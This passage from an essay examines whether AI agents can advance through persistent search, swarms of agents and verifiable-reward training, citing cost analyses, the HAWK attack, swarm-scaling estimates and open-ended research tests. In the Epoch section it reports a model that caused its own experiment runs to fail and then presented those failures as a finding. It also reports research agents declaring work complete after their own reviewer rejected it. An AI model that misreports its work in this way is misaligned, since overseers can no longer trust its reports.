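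A noisy measurement can mislead in the same way. METR (2026) set agents to work on the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Training times vary a little from run to run, so the best time from many trials is partly luck. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress but had spent their budgets collecting lucky timings. When METR measured their final programs again, it found no improvement over the starting point.

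Checkers can also fail by being too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested AI-written checkers for agents' work. In one batch of 222, about a third rejected every answer in the test, right or wrong. With a checker like that, T is zero and an agent could keep trying forever without success.

These errors do more harm when an agent builds on its earlier results. *NOVA* (2026) shows mathematically that if a checker's rate of false acceptances stays fixed, wrong results can enter a growing store of knowledge faster than new true ones, and then influence what the system tries next. Saving progress therefore carries a risk, because the 40-attempt route through the 20 stages depends on every saved stage being correct.

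### Levin's search, and why guidance matters

In theory, brute force can solve any solvable problem with a reliable checker. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a method that runs all possible programs side by side and gives short ones more time. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share, so a program of L bits gets about 1/2^L of the total. If that program would find and check the answer in T steps, Levin's method will get there in roughly

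*2^L × T*

steps, without anyone having to know in advance which program is the good one. The method needs no intelligence, only patience, and for a fixed program the factor 2^L stays the same however large the problem it has to solve.

That factor grows exponentially with the length of the program. A 100-bit program is about as long as a twelve-letter word. A computer running a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to reach that program, even if the program itself finished in a single step. Any program that did something interesting would probably be much longer, and a search for superintelligence would also lack the reliable test that the method requires.

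A trained model reduces the number of attempts needed by making good programs more likely than bad ones. Suppose the answer is a program of 100 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 64. Blind guessing would choose among about 10^180 possibilities. If a model gives the right next character a 90% chance at every point, it will write the whole program correctly once in about 38,000 attempts. At 95%, it needs only about 170. This fairly small improvement in the model's guesses eliminates more than 99% of the attempts, and training on the results of earlier searches is one way to achieve it.

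Guidance can also steer the search away from the right answer. Training makes familiar answers more likely, which necessarily makes others less likely, so a very unusual answer could be less likely to come up than in a blind search. Blind search would be hopeless in such a case too, but this is one way Ruthenis could be right about unfamiliar problems.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed the conjecture for nearly 80 years. According to OpenAI, the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not from a system built to search through proof strategies, and it used algebraic number theory, which few people had expected to be relevant. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so there was some selection. But this proof,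 like the Navier–Stokes one, is far too long for blind search to have found, so the success came mostly from the model's guidance of the search.

### What the attempts cost

In a series of essays introduced in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord argues that improvements in AI require exponentially more computing power. He is especially doubtful about *inference scaling*, getting better results from a trained model by using more computation each time somebody uses it. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for inference on every task. AlphaCode illustrates his concern, since a thousandfold increase in tries only about doubled its success rate.

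*Agent Economics* uses the half-life rule to question how soon agents will be affordable for long tasks. Paying a person for ten times as many hours costs about ten times as much, but the expected cost of retrying an agent until it succeeds grows exponentially with the length of the task. That exponential growth occurs only if the agent can't save its progress, and growth is much slower under Hamilton's curve.

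In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tried to measure what agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. He used a METR chart showing how agents' time horizons grew as METR let them spend more. At their most economical, the agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with about $120 for a software engineer. They cost much more as they approached the longest tasks they could manage. Grok 4 went from 40 cents an hour to $13, and OpenAI's o3 reached $350. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially from model to model, and warned that METR's trend might partly reflect spending that couldn't continue. He also noted that the chart covered few models and probably overstated the prices of OpenAI's models.

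Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replied that a higher bill may only reflect a larger task. If an agent spends $3 on a one-hour task and $30 on a ten-hour one, its hourly rate hasn't changed. Its price advantage shrinks only if its cost rises relative to what a person would cost for the same work. The essay illustrates this with invented numbers, so it doesn't establish whether real agents are losing that advantage.

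A later reanalysis of METR's public data found that successful runs near each model's 50% horizon cost around 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Ord had based his cost estimates on the spending limit at which a model reached a given horizon, but that limit has to be large enough to pay for successes on much longer tasks. GPT-5, for example, typically spent $1.29 when it succeeded on tasks of one to two hours, while Ord's method implied a budget of more than $10. This seems a good criticism, and it removes most of the support for his claim about hourly costs. It does not affect his point that each model's returns eventually flatten. The 3% figure may also understate agents' costs, since they tend to succeed on the tasks that are cheap for them.

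Taken at face value, it means a company could afford about 33 attempts before an agent cost as much as a person. That is enough for tasks about five times as long as the agent's horizon under Ord's original rule, or about fifteen times as long with κ at 0.6. Both figures assume a perfect checker and independent attempts, so the gain in practice will usually be smaller. Even a fivefold gain would be worth a lot of money, but if horizons double every four months, better models would provide the same gain in about nine months.

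METR's training contest allowed a comparison of how much agents and people improve speed for the same money. From interviews with two leading contestants, METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 worth of labour, on each 1% improvement. It then gave agents budgets of more than $10,000. The best agents, which used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did better than a person would have with the same money only up to a certain budget, which was at most about $3,000, and beyond it a person would have done better.

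Even if an agent can beat a person with $1,000, METR argues that running it ten times won't produce ten times the improvement. It compares the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches soon strips them, and running it again doesn't extend its reach. The agents' set-up was wasteful, with 70–90% of the money in most runs spent on experiments, but METR doubts that a more efficient one would have raised the final speed much. Newer models may well find improvements that these agents couldn't.

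The other reply to Ord is that expensive attempts may be worth the money. A reader in the discussion thread pointed him to OpenAI's argument that the value of better models rises with their cost. It is hard to say whether that is true on average, but a single success can justify a large expense.

### The HAWK attack

Most of the famous results of 2026 have no published cost. An exception is the attack on HAWK that Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes. HAWK is a proposed digital signature system meant to remain secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition. Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, also reports the finding in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

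A team of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a 67-million-fold reduction. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

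At the $150 an hour that METR uses for skilled labour, $100,000 would buy about four months of one person's time. That sum is a lot to spend on a piece of software, but it is cheap for a research result that specialists had missed.

The agents also had a clear target. Earlier work had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematics would make an attack possible. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, says that the attack "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics" but extends well-known tools. The author finds this worrying, because there must be many more places where known tools would work if anyone had the patience to apply them. Benson-Tilsen would also have predicted that the attack would rely on known tools, so it is better evidence of what persistence can achieve than of an ability to invent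 new concepts.

One agent had dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. If the first agent had been working alone, it might never have returned to the idea.

The price of one success doesn't show how likely success is. Anthropic calls HAWK and a companion result the strongest attacks it has found, and reports only small improvements against several other systems. If only one project in five went as well as HAWK, each success would cost an average of $500,000 rather than $100,000.

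The companion result was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. It also cost about $100,000. At first the agents made no progress because Claude kept concluding that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. More attempts based on the same assumption would probably have failed too. The researcher had to tell Claude that models tend to abandon this problem as impossible. Claude then rewrote its own instructions and began to look for new ideas.

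The two attacks also differed in how they could be checked. Anthropic could confirm the HAWK attack by running it, but nobody can run the AES attack, because it requires 2^105 encrypted messages, so people had to check the reasoning. Claude took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct. At $150 an hour, their time would have cost nearly half as much as the search.

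## Whether many agents together can solve harder problems

In the HAWK project, one agent found a use for an idea that another had dismissed. Running many agents at once should make this more common, but it may only make the work faster. Ten agents might finish a week of one agent's work in two days and still be unable to solve any problem that one agent couldn't.

For many companies, speed alone is a good enough reason to use many agents. In *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, Andrew Ng points out that letting one model think for longer improves its answers but keeps users waiting, while agents working in parallel can do more without the delay. Ng admits that dividing a complex task among agents is difficult, as it is with human engineers, but he expects that a very large number will be able to work productively in parallel. An intelligence explosion might need more than speed,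 because it may require solving problems that a single agent never could.

### How much work a swarm does

Doubling the number of researchers on a problem usually less than doubles the progress, partly because they duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and measure it with an exponent, λ. If N agents work together, they do the work of

*N^λ*

agents. When λ is 1, 100 agents do the work of 100. When λ is 0.5 they do the work of 10, and when it is 0 they do the work of one.

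Ord applied this idea to AI in "Swarm Scaling", an essay from autumn 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord found a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so their number roughly measures how much computation it uses.

This figure is enough to work out λ. Suppose the single agent used 1 million tokens. The swarm then used 2 million, or 500,000 per agent, and because its members ran side by side they could finish in half the time. The four agents therefore worked at twice the rate of one:

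*4^λ = 2, so λ = 0.5*

Ord also estimated that using ten times as many agents helps as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. A swarm of N agents finishes a task N^λ times as fast as one agent but uses N^(1−λ) times as many tokens.

| Agents | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Extra tokens if λ = 0.5 | Speed-up if λ = 0.7 | Extra tokens if λ = 0.7 |
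|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2× | 2× | 2.6× | 1.5× |
| 100 | 10× | 10× | 25× | 4× |
| 10,000 | 100× | 100× | 630× | 16× |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000× | 1,000× | 16,000× | 63× |

The bottom rows are speculative, since an exponent that fits four agents may not fit a million. They are also very sensitive to λ. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.7 makes little difference for four agents, but it increases the speed-up for a million agents sixteenfold.

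Ord concluded that the main reason to use a swarm is to save time, since one agent given longer would get the same result for half the tokens. This assumes that the single agent keeps making progress. Greenblatt's agents soon stopped improving their understanding of a large codebase, and if one agent gets permanently stuck on a problem that a swarm can solve, waiting longer won't help. The formula can't describe that case, because it measures a swarm by how long one agent would take to do the same thing.

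Ord wrote that he had "hoped that the value of λ for AI agents would be lower", because a lower value would make an intelligence explosion less likely. A company that automated its research could suddenly run the equivalent of a million researchers. If λ were 0.1, they would do the work of about four, which would make little difference to the company. At 0.5, they would do the work of a thousand. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the returns could increase as people learn how to make agents coordinate. He cites the break-in at Hugging Face as a case where agents achieved more together than they would have separately.

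### Naam's distinction between speed and intelligence

Naam also starts from diminishing returns, but he thinks they make an explosion less likely. He grants that swarms bring speed but doubts that they add much *intelligence*, meaning the ability to solve harder problems. His charts compare the gains measured in experiments with the gains assumed in studies that predict an explosion. The measured gains are already far smaller at 100 agents, and the gap grows to several orders of magnitude when he extends the curves to a billion agents.

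The size of that gap depends heavily on the shape of the curves. Naam measures each curve in units of its gain from one agent to ten. If the work done grows as the square root of the number of agents, as it does when λ is 0.5, the gain is about 4 units at 100 agents and nearly 15,000 at a billion. If each tenfold increase in agents instead adds the same number of points to a test score, the gain is 2 units at 100 agents and only 9 at a billion. Small, noisy experiments might not distinguish these curves, even though the gains at a billion agents are vastly different. Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change.

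Ord and Naam can both be right, because Ord measures effort and Naam measures results. Suppose an agent's score on some test rises by 10 points whenever it gets ten times as many tokens. With λ at 0.5, a million agents do the work of a thousand, but their score rises by only 30 points. Ord's number is more useful for estimating how much sooner a swarm would finish research that one agent could do alone, while Naam's is more useful for guessing whether the swarm would solve something new, if the test is good. A score can also flatten because the test is flawed, as critics of Thorstad's similar argument pointed out.

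Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. These figures are good evidence that token counts exaggerate progress. Treating tokens as agents would put λ at about 0.1, but the figures are poor evidence about λ because experiments also need chips, and a company can't increase its chip supply 124-fold whenever token use rises that much. One well-chosen experiment may also be as useful as several careless ones.

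He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems without a breakthrough in how well agents divide problems. He suspects that the obstacle may lie in machine learning problems themselves. To test his view, he makes predictions about a natural experiment in data that Anthropic had recently released, and lists other measurements to watch. Perhaps the clearest evidence against his view would be a problem that a team of agents solves reliably but that a single agent using the same model cannot solve, however long it runs.

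### Tasks as networks of steps

The model in *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) makes it easier to examine Naam's suspicion about the structure of problems. It represents a task as a network of steps, where each step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. If a task consists of ten separate chains of ten equal steps, ten agents can finish it ten times as fast as one, but an eleventh would have nothing to do. If the same 100 steps form a single chain, adding even a second agent saves no time.

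Chai designed his networks to resemble the search for a good recipe for training an AI model. Each step is a variation on an earlier recipe, and some steps combine several. He fitted the pattern of connections to two real searches from internal experiments on recursive self-improvement, one for a language model and one for an image generator.

A typical network has 723 steps in 17 layers, and a step in the deepest layer takes ten times as long as one in the first. With Chai's settings, the steps take roughly 3,000 units of time in total, and the longest chain of steps takes about 94. Even an unlimited number of agents could finish only about 30 times faster than one agent. On a task like this, λ would not stay constant, because the benefit of adding agents would eventually disappear.

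Chai scores a search in two ways, which roughly match Naam's distinction. *Coverage* is the share of steps the agents have finished, and the *best score* is the value of the best recipe they have found. Extra agents can raise coverage quickly because many steps are usually ready at once. The best recipes are harder to reach. In the real searches they were 94% and 92% of the way down the network, so even a huge swarm would have had to go through nearly every layer in order. In Chai's model, the share of variations that are better than the recipe they came from also falls with depth, from about five in six near the start to about one in three in the deepest layer.

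Having more agents can also help find a better recipe because they can start in different directions, and nobody knows in advance which directions are most promising. On Chai's scale, the best recipe in a typical network scores about 0.83, but about one network in six contains a recipe that scores 0.95. If six teams started in different directions, there would be about a two-thirds chance that at least one was searching such a network, although it would still have to find the recipe. This model of the search doesn't allow for an agent clever enough to skip several layers, which is one way a more capable AI model could outperform a larger swarm.

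If real AI research has a similar structure, an intelligence explosion also requires overcoming limits on parallel work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers a ceiling on how well research inputs can work in parallel. Whether an explosion occurs then depends partly on how quickly better technology raises that ceiling.

### Experiments with teams of agents

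*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents across 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computation budget, so teams could not do better just by using more computation. The best teams did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning game, in which each move depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse.

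A single value of λ can't easily explain these results. If four agents split one agent's budget equally and λ is 0.5, they do the work of two agents that each have a quarter of the budget, which is half the work of the single agent. Any λ below 1 implies that splitting a fixed budget makes things worse. λ would have to be above 1 for the financial teams, perhaps because each agent could concentrate on one part of the analysis without the rest cluttering its context window. Ord's estimate is therefore best treated as specific to the tasks it was based on, and λ may be different for AI research.

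The way agents were organised also mattered. Mistakes grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, but 4.4-fold with a central coordinator. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen performance once a single agent could do more than 45% of the tasks. Swarms could still be useful for the hardest problems as models improve, since those are by definition problems that single agents mostly fail. The 45% threshold is only approximate, because the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in performance.

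A newer paper, *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), tested more directly whether a team can do what one agent can't. It used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Teams of three or five agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, shared a log of their findings. Each agent had to choose a different approach and could adopt another agent's only after seeing clearly better results.

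Teams of five finished 8% of games. Taking the best result from five agents working separately gave only 2.2%, and it took 33 separate agents to match the team. In one game, single agents failed in all 64 attempts, while the team succeeded 65% of the time. Bad luck among the single agents can't easily explain this gap. If each had a 5% chance of success, 64 failures in a row would be plausible, but at least one of five separate agents would succeed only about 23% of the time.

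This is the best experimental evidence that working in groups can extend what agents can do, but it lacks an important comparison. Each agent had a limited number of actions per level, so a team of five had five times as many actions as one agent. Park and colleagues did not test a single agent with that many actions, which might also have worked out the rules. Almost all the gain in finished games came from four of the 25 games, and teams did slightly worse than separate agents on seven. Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on these games, so one agent running a newer model can do what once took a team of agents running older models.

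The teams' advantage also depended on a reliable way to measure progress. In another test, agents had to write the smallest program that recognised handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human entry and 3,160 for the best of the separate agents. On computer tasks where partial solutions were hard to rank, two communicating agents did no better than the better of two separate ones. Teams also did worse than separate agents when budgets were small, because coordinating used up tokens before it brought any benefit.

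Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler reached a more limited conclusion in August 2026 with SwarmWorld, a simulated world in which agents build on each other's inventions. They found "a bounded form of swarm advantage" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *SwarmWorld*). According to a summary by Envisioning, societies of agents developed broader and more resilient collections of technologies than isolated agents did, but the isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single strongest object. Park's teams did produce a record-breaking program, possibly because they had a clear score to improve, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

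Agents may also become better at teamwork. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as efficient when they can use each other like tools, with a clear request and a clear answer. They do worse as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no obvious hierarchy. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in how well current models direct a swarm, and letting the models reuse lessons from earlier runs consistently improved their performance. If training can raise λ in this way, Naam's extrapolation from today's agents will be too pessimistic, though teamwork would not shorten a chain of steps that have to happen in order.

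### Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes

Translating a known proof into a language that a computer can check is a nearly ideal job for a swarm of agents. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, so the agents that formalized it in 2026 already knew that the theorem was true and roughly how the argument went. They could divide the proof into thousands of smaller statements. Once a statement's exact wording is settled, an agent can use it before anyone has proved it, so agents can work on many dependent steps at the same time.

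Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude finished the formalization in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of agents worked on it, and at first they failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on others and which statements were ready to work on.

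In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described how 1,000 agents had repeated the feat in 28.7 hours without that platform or a researcher to direct them. One agent led and the other 999 helped, using an ordinary shared database to claim tasks and leave notes for each other. Running so many agents took some engineering. When the team had tried putting 100 agents on one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory or other resources.

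We can't calculate λ from the two runs because we can't tell how much of the speed-up came from having more agents. The second team also had a newer model, and Anthropic gave it 47 proved lemmas from the first run. If "dozens" meant 50 agents, then 20 times as many agents finished about nine times sooner, which would make λ roughly 0.74 if the extra agents accounted for the whole speed-up. But with λ below 1, a larger swarm of the same agents should use more tokens, and this one used only a third as many, so something else must have made the work easier.

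In October the company Axiom Math announced that agents had also formalized the classification of finite simple groups. That theorem was well suited to the same approach, since about a hundred mathematicians had written its original proof across hundreds of papers. Both formalizations are strong evidence that swarms can finish enormous projects quickly, but much weaker evidence that they can solve harder problems, because people had already found the proofs.

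Navier–Stokes is different because nobody had a proof to follow. The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages, an average of 270 each, so no single agent is likely to have done more than a small part of the work. With λ between 0.5 and 0.7, a swarm of that size does the work of 100 to 630 agents, so one agent would need between three months and almost two years to match each day of the swarm's work. If a single agent could have found the proof eventually, the swarm only found it faster, though hardly anyone would have waited that long when a better model might arrive in a few months. If the agents needed each other's discoveries to make progress, as Park's teams may have, then the swarm solved a problem that no single agent could have solved.

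The proof is consistent with either account. OpenAI's figures describe the swarm that succeeded but don't show whether a smaller one could have. Running the same model on the problem again with 100 agents and far more time would better test what the other 9,900 contributed.

There is also some doubt about how much of the proof the agents worked out themselves. Smith, introducing Naam's article, linked to a VentureBeat report that OpenAI could not rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex, its coding tool. This is not evidence that it did benefit, and it does not affect the proof, which passed its computer check. But if the data contained unpublished ideas about the problem, the agents may have started with part of the solution. The Fermat experiment is easier to interpret on this point, because Anthropic chose the 47 lemmas itself and could say exactly how much help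 its agents had received.

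## Whether success on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended work

A company that has used 10,000 agents to find one proof can train its next model on the record of how they found it, and that model may need fewer agents for a similar problem. AlphaZero's network learned from its own searches in much the same way. Persistence could lead to general ability if these gains carry over to work that no checker can grade. Otherwise, agents could keep proving theorems while remaining poor at most of what people do.

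The usual method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which doesn't require anyone to show the model how to solve a problem. The model writes several answers to the same problem, perhaps eight, and a checker gives each right answer a 1 and each wrong answer a 0. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average and less likely to write ones like the rest.

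A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could replace search. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Suppose that each round of training multiplies the odds of a right answer by 100:

| Chance per attempt at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% |
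| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, a problem that took 1,000 attempts on average takes about one after two rounds. The last row never changes, because training that only adjusts the odds of the model's own answers can't make it produce an answer it would never write. The third row has nearly the same problem in practice. If a model has one chance in a million of answering correctly, all eight of its answers will almost certainly be wrong, so none will score above the average and the model will learn nothing from them. Even at 1 in 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a right answer.

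### Whether training adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares trained models with the *base models* they were trained from, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. It uses a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. When k is 1, this measures how reliable the model is, and when k is large, it measures how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

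The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

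Training can increase the number of problems a model solves at the first attempt while reducing the number it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 25% chance on each of 80 problems and no chance on another 20. On average it solves 20 of the 100 at the first attempt, and it solves practically all of the 80 within 64 attempts. After training, it has an 80% chance on each of 50 problems and no chance on the rest. It now solves 40 on average at the first attempt but will never solve more than 50. Training favours the approaches that pass most often, so the model can lose an approach that rarely works, along with the ability to solve the problems that needed it.

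A base model with hundreds of attempts might also guess some answers, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. In one set of 25 such problems, the base model solved 24 by sound reasoning at least once. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was quite likely to write the solutions the trained model wrote, though they tested this on only two problems.

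They concluded that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. *Distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did expand what the model could solve.

A November 2026 test on a newer model, Qwen3-14B, appears to support this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The drop in pass@64 may be a single problem, since the two scores equal 20 out of 30 and 19 out of 30, and contest mathematics tests commonly have 30 problems.

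Other researchers have found that pass@k improves after training, even for large k. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Training makes the model more reliable at simple steps it could already do, so it can combine them into long solutions that the base model never produced. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of getting all ten right is one in ten billion, which practical testing could not distinguish from zero. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the chance of a full solution rises to about 35%.

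The choice of practice problems may matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum of easier problems followed by harder ones can take a model beyond what its base model can do. This may be because easier practice leads to more right answers to learn from on hard problems. If it raises the chance of solving a hard problem from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, about a third of groups of eight attempts will contain a right answer.

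So the results of Yue and colleagues are good evidence about one way of training fairly small models, but much weaker evidence about a limit on reinforcement learning itself. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond the abilities of its base model, and they suggested letting models act over many steps and learn from the results, as agents do.

Their result on distillation also supports the case for persistence. Thousands of agents with a reliable checker can solve problems that one agent almost never would, which makes the group a stronger teacher than any of its members. A company that trains a model on the group's solutions is doing something close to distillation, even if the teacher and the student started as the same model. But the checker has to pick out the right solutions before training, and most work doesn't have a reliable checker.

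### Two research questions without an answer key

Over the past year, agents have done well on many tests of AI research in which software scores the result. But the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that in real research, people often can't tell straight away whether they have succeeded and have to keep reconsidering their approach.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, designed a test of this kind of work. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is being used on unfamiliar data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to rented chips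 to turn each question into a paper. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. (Singularity Hub, a technology news site, reported on this same study in August, so its article is not separate evidence.)

The original authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. They went wrong when those ideas ran into problems. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches within 14 hours, gave up on each, and wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that reasoning a "proof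 by example" fallacy.

Neither agent started over, though each had more than half of its model budget left. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper. In a sense these agents were not persistent enough. An agent whose proof fails the Lean check has to try something else, but these agents could respond to criticism by making their claims more modest, and they did so repeatedly.

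Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It chose better data but made no new contribution either.

Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Narayanan co-wrote the study, and the team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Conference reviewing is also unreliable, though papers scoring 1 and 2 are not borderline. More seriously, no human researchers attempted the same questions in the same six days. The original authors had spent months on those questions, and many good researchers would have had little to show after a week.

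The team also asked twelve collaborators, who study agents for a living, for predictions beforehand. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but this didn't happen.

### Ordinary work at Epoch AI

The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, designing graphics and drafting short articles. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in the October round. The graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

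In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The paper still counts this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about those models. The evaluated models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment.

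Less than a month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six recent models, including those two, had again failed to meet the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of scores from benchmarks with clear answers. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

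The fact that no model passed any task shows less than it might seem to, because if testers remove the tasks that AI can do, it will always fail the rest. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

An average score is also a poor guide to how far away success is. Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements, and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one. Its average score will be 95%, but only 36% of its reports will meet all 20. If the chance rises to 99%, 82% will. Models could therefore improve for a long time without replacing anybody at Epoch and then take over several tasks quite suddenly.

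### Choosing experiments

A test from October 2026 seems to contradict all this. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wanted to measure *research taste*, the judgment researchers use to choose problems, design experiments and interpret results. They tested the last two of these skills on eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model.

The model under test decided which experiments to run but wrote no code. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried out the experiments and reported the results. Human experts had the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much chip time the models and experts needed to reach a given score. If an expert needed 40 hours and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

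The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed about 17 hours to match what the best expert did in 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above human level. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn spread 24 experts over eight tasks and compared the model with the best attempt on each task, so the best expert was the best of about three people.

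The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which means they have become much quicker at reaching good results. Their final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

#### Why the results differ

Jaffe and Sherburn and Kirgis and colleagues both tested Claude Opus 4.8, so newer models can't explain the contradiction between their results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the model a multiplier of 0.84, close to the best human experts. Kirgis and colleagues gave it a week and got two papers that the original authors rejected outright. Differences in the tasks and the grading must account for most of the gap.

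One obvious candidate is the score, since a researcher in the TasteVal test could find out after every experiment whether the latest version was better than the last. Jaffe and Sherburn checked how much this mattered by making "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the model didn't know how it would be scored. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts also hadn't attempted the messy versions, so people's performance might have fallen as much.

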